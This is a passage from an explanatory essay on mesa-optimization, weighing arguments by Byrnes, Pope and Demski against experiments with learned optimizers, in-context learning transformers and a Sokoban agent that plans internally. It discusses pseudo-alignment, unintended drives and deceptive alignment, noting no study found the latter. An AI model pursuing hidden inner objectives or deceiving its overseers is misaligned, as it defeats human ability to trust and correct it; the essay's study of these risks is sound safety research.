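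Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, expects the opposite outcome, arguing that learned solutions have eventually replaced hand-designed ones throughout the history of machine learning. This has hardly begun with optimizers. AdamW and Muon are hand-designed, and Celo2 became usable on larger models partly because its designers put hand-designed parts back.

Byrnes also argues from efficiency. A network that needs an ordinary computer memory may have to imitate one with matrix multiplications, which could be slower by many orders of magnitude. Byrnes allows an exception where the inner algorithm suits the network's operations. One step of gradient descent on a linear regression fits this exception well, because a linear attention layer can perform exactly that calculation.

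Byrnes says the argument is weakest for a system that starts with a lot of knowledge and can also keep learning without the outer loop. Byrnes doubts that training would produce one, because the more a system knows at the start, the less it gains from learning. The transformers that learned from their context and later memorized the labels instead are an example. But a system still gains from learning if training keeps presenting tasks that its stored knowledge doesn't cover. Ordinary text may present such tasks, because a document often contains names and facts that appear nowhere else, and a model has to learn them from that document.

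None of this is meant as reassurance. Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems whether people or a search designs the learner.

### Pope: a billion inner steps for each outer step

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow and spread to many areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite human history, in which brains gained abilities far faster than evolution could have built them in. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this happened for reasons that do not apply to AI training.

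If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Pope argues that in most animals, death then erases what the brain has learned. Human culture let some of it survive. Even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. The jump in human capabilities came from preserving learning that had previously been lost. AI developers put most of their computing into one large training run, so an inner learner would have no comparable loss to recover.

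Pope suggests identifying an evolution-style inner optimizer by looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer loop does. None of the discovered learners comes near this ratio. VeLO's inner runs lasted up to 200,000 steps, about 5,000 times too few, and each started from random weights, so nothing like culture could accumulate between them. When researchers used learned optimizers to train new ones, training either diverged or did no better than with Adam.

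Pope goes further and considers a difference of several orders of magnitude between the loops implausible because it would waste resources. VeLO has such a difference, at least when measured in steps. But Celo2 later did better than VeLO on several large tasks with a tiny fraction of the meta-training, which supports Pope's point about waste.

Culture may not explain the human case as fully as Pope suggests. Many songbirds learn their songs from older birds, and chimpanzees pass on ways of using tools, but neither has had a comparable explosion in abilities. Pope's argument is also mainly about the speed of progress, so it does not rebut Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that selection on behavior leaves a system with unintended drives.

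Pope argues that each modern person is a new training run, with the same inborn learning process but different data, rather than a trained system facing unfamiliar inputs, so a preference for contraception over children shows little about how a finished AI would generalize. The recurrent networks that learn from reward complicate this distinction, since they also start learning afresh in each episode. Networks trained on slot-machine arms with linked payoffs were at a disadvantage when the arms were independent, because the outer loop had built the assumption of linked payoffs into their learning process. An inner learner can therefore generalize badly because of an assumption it inherited, even when every episode is a new run.

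Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress by other routes either. AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out data that gives them new abilities. Pope expects seeking out data to be riskier, because it could gradually change a system's values, but thinks researchers can test both routes on current systems.

### Demski: control without search

Demski (2021), in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, asks whether inner search deserves so much attention. A mesa-searcher searches through options for good ones, as in the standard definition. A mesa-controller steers effectively towards some outcome by any means, including a thermostat-like rule or a store of memorized moves. Demski's third category, mesa-learning, is when a system learns how to learn although its designers only wanted it to learn a task. Mesa-learning may or may not involve search.

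Demski argues that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective at causing harm, they are equally concerning. The boundary between them is also unclear. In the example of the seven cars, a program could find the best weight of 4.48 by trying hundreds of values, by taking steps of gradient descent, or by using a formula that gives the answer at once. All three methods lead to the same predictions, but only the first is plainly a search.

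The researcher Richard Ngo objected that a definition this broad includes every highly competent system. Demski then narrowed it to systems that are not entirely short-sighted, but did not settle on a precise definition of short-sightedness. The narrower version excludes a system that answers each question without regard to what happens afterwards. A commenter on the post preferred to talk about competent policies, some of which search or learn, and wondered whether the word "mesa-optimizer" identifies a useful category.

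Demski also considers drawing the line instead at whether the system represents its objective explicitly. A system without such a representation might behave badly in an unfamiliar situation, but it would have little reason to err repeatedly in the same direction. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly conceded in a footnote that they assumed search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but were unsure whether it is necessary or sufficient.

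### Does a reserved learning step count?

Lion, VeLO and Celo2 are products of meta-optimization, so they don't count as mesa-optimization under the definitions of Hubinger and colleagues.

AutoML-Zero is harder to classify because its programs could leave the learning step empty. Whether a program could have scored well without learning is a better test than whether it had a step reserved for learning. A program could have done so when the tasks came from one teacher, but not when they came from many.

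The choice of update rule may also matter little for the concerns in this debate. Pope predicts that replacing Adam with Lion would barely affect how nice a language model is, because he thinks models take their values mostly from their training data. This is a prediction, not a measured result. Lion's bound on the weights shows that an update rule can change which model training produces, but it is only weak evidence that the rule would change the model's values.

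### Did any discovered learner have its own objective?

The systems found by these searches differ in what they work towards and in where that aim came from.

| System | What it works towards | Where the aim came from |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | A lower loss, within a bound on the weights | People supply the loss; the bound follows from the rule |
| AutoML-Zero's backpropagation program | A smaller gap between prediction and answer | The search built the error term; the tasks supplied the answers |
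| DQNReg | A lower value of an evolved loss | The search, in a place reserved for a loss |
| CG-FPD's planner | Predicted reward plus a bonus for continuing | A language model, during a search |
| Pole-balancing controller | An upright pole | Selection, though the program represents no such aim |
| Transformers trained on number sequences | A linear model that fits the earlier items | Training, with no reserved learning step |

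DQNReg has an explicit objective that no programmer wrote and that differs from the reward used in the outer loop. But this objective only determines how an agent estimates values. People supplied the gradient descent that minimizes it, and the agent still picks the actions it expects to earn the most reward.

CG-FPD's planner comes closer to the definition, but its designers were looking for a learning algorithm, so this too is meta-optimization.

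The transformers fit the definition of mesa-optimization best, because they were trained only to predict the next item. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible weights for ones that do well. By that standard, a network that fits a linear model in its layers contains an optimizer. When given separate regression examples, the network still paired items as it had in its training sequences, so it learned competently but partly from the wrong pairs. This resembles pseudo-alignment on a very small scale, although the inner optimizer's criterion concerns only how well some numbers fit, not any state of the world.

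An outer loop might favor an inner criterion unlike its own because the inner one can give faster feedback. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes two-level systems in which a slow outer loss, such as death or bankruptcy, measures what matters, while a faster inner loss guides everyday learning and may be wrong. The outer loss corrects the inner one only while selection continues. DQNReg fits this pattern because its loss, which gives slightly false values after every step, was more useful than waiting for the final reward.

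No study of these systems reports anything like deceptive alignment, and most of the systems could hardly meet the conditions for it. Lion and VeLO, for example, receive no information about the search that selected them.

### Does ordinary training favor inner learners?

The best evidence of inner search comes from outside the research on learning algorithms. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* examines an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. The paper reports signs of plans in the network's activity, and altering them changed what the agent did. The agent also performed better when it had extra time to compute, and this ability appeared at about the same time in training as the plans. The procedure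 it learned resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

This result supports the prediction that ordinary training on difficult planning tasks can produce inner search. Nobody was searching for optimizers, and nobody designed a part of the agent for planning. The result is little evidence of inner learning, however, because an agent can plan a route through one puzzle without getting better at the next. The agent's plans also aimed at the goal rewarded in training, so the experiment can't show whether it would pursue a different goal elsewhere.

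For language models, the evidence is mixed. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning, which would make every capable language model an inner learner. In what they call a wild guess, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights and 126 layers, consisted largely of shallow memorized patterns, with some deeper structure. Their reason is that it can take only about 500 sequential steps before it must produce its next piece of text. If each layer can take one step of gradient descent, as in the small transformers, a single pass through Llama allows at most 126 such steps. A model that writes out its reasoning can compute for longer, and by August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares thought newer models seemed less shallow.

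Large language models probably combine memorization with inner learning, and improvement from examples in their input does not reveal the proportions.

### Researchers as the outer loop

People invent optimizers, test them on small models, publish the winners and discard the rest. This looks like an outer loop, with each training run as an inner one. Byrnes accepts that engineers play the role of evolution here but calls the process intelligent design, because engineers form theories about why an algorithm works and can change many parts of it at once. With Lion, for example, mathematicians worked out that its weight decay imposes a bound, and others then changed the decay to remove it. A search that selects by score alone could have found that change only by trying it.

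In other respects, researchers do behave like a noisy selection process. New optimizers often looked twice as fast as AdamW because the comparison used poor settings for AdamW, so the field was selecting partly for weak baselines. Researchers also depend on proxy tasks, as the Lion search did. Pope quotes OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the company says that extensive tuning at full size was not feasible and that it predicted some results from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. With only a few full-sized runs, selecting among them can supply only a few bits of information.

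If researchers are the outer loop, they have selected gradient descent with a loss that people wrote. This is meta-optimization by hand, and it does not show that selection creates hidden objectives. It also leaves open what happens one level down, where gradient descent selects the weights of a network that may itself learn or search. Byrnes's comparison describes researchers selecting a learning algorithm, and Buckman's describes gradient descent selecting a network, so both can be correct. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe arises when gradient descent selects the network.

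### "It always happens" and "it was built in"

The experiments contradict a strong reading of the evolution comparison, in which any powerful enough outer loop produces an inner learner. Transformers trained on few tasks memorized them. Some recurrent networks never tried the risky arm of a slot machine, even though learning was slightly better. Other networks learned from their context for a while and then lost the ability. More training made this loss worse, so too little optimization can't explain it.

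The opposite claim, that designers always put the learner there themselves, holds for Lion and VeLO, but not for the robot controllers that adapted without a learning function or any reward signal, or for the transformers that fitted models to number sequences. The weaker claim that designers created the conditions for learning is harder to dismiss. In nearly all the controlled experiments, they chose tasks on which fixed behavior would fail and gave the system enough memory to learn, even where they supplied no learning rule.

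Language models learn from examples in their input, although nobody chose ordinary text as training data for that purpose. But their designers did choose the transformer, whose large memory suits this kind of learning much better than an LSTM's does. So even for language models, how much the designers built in is a matter of degree.
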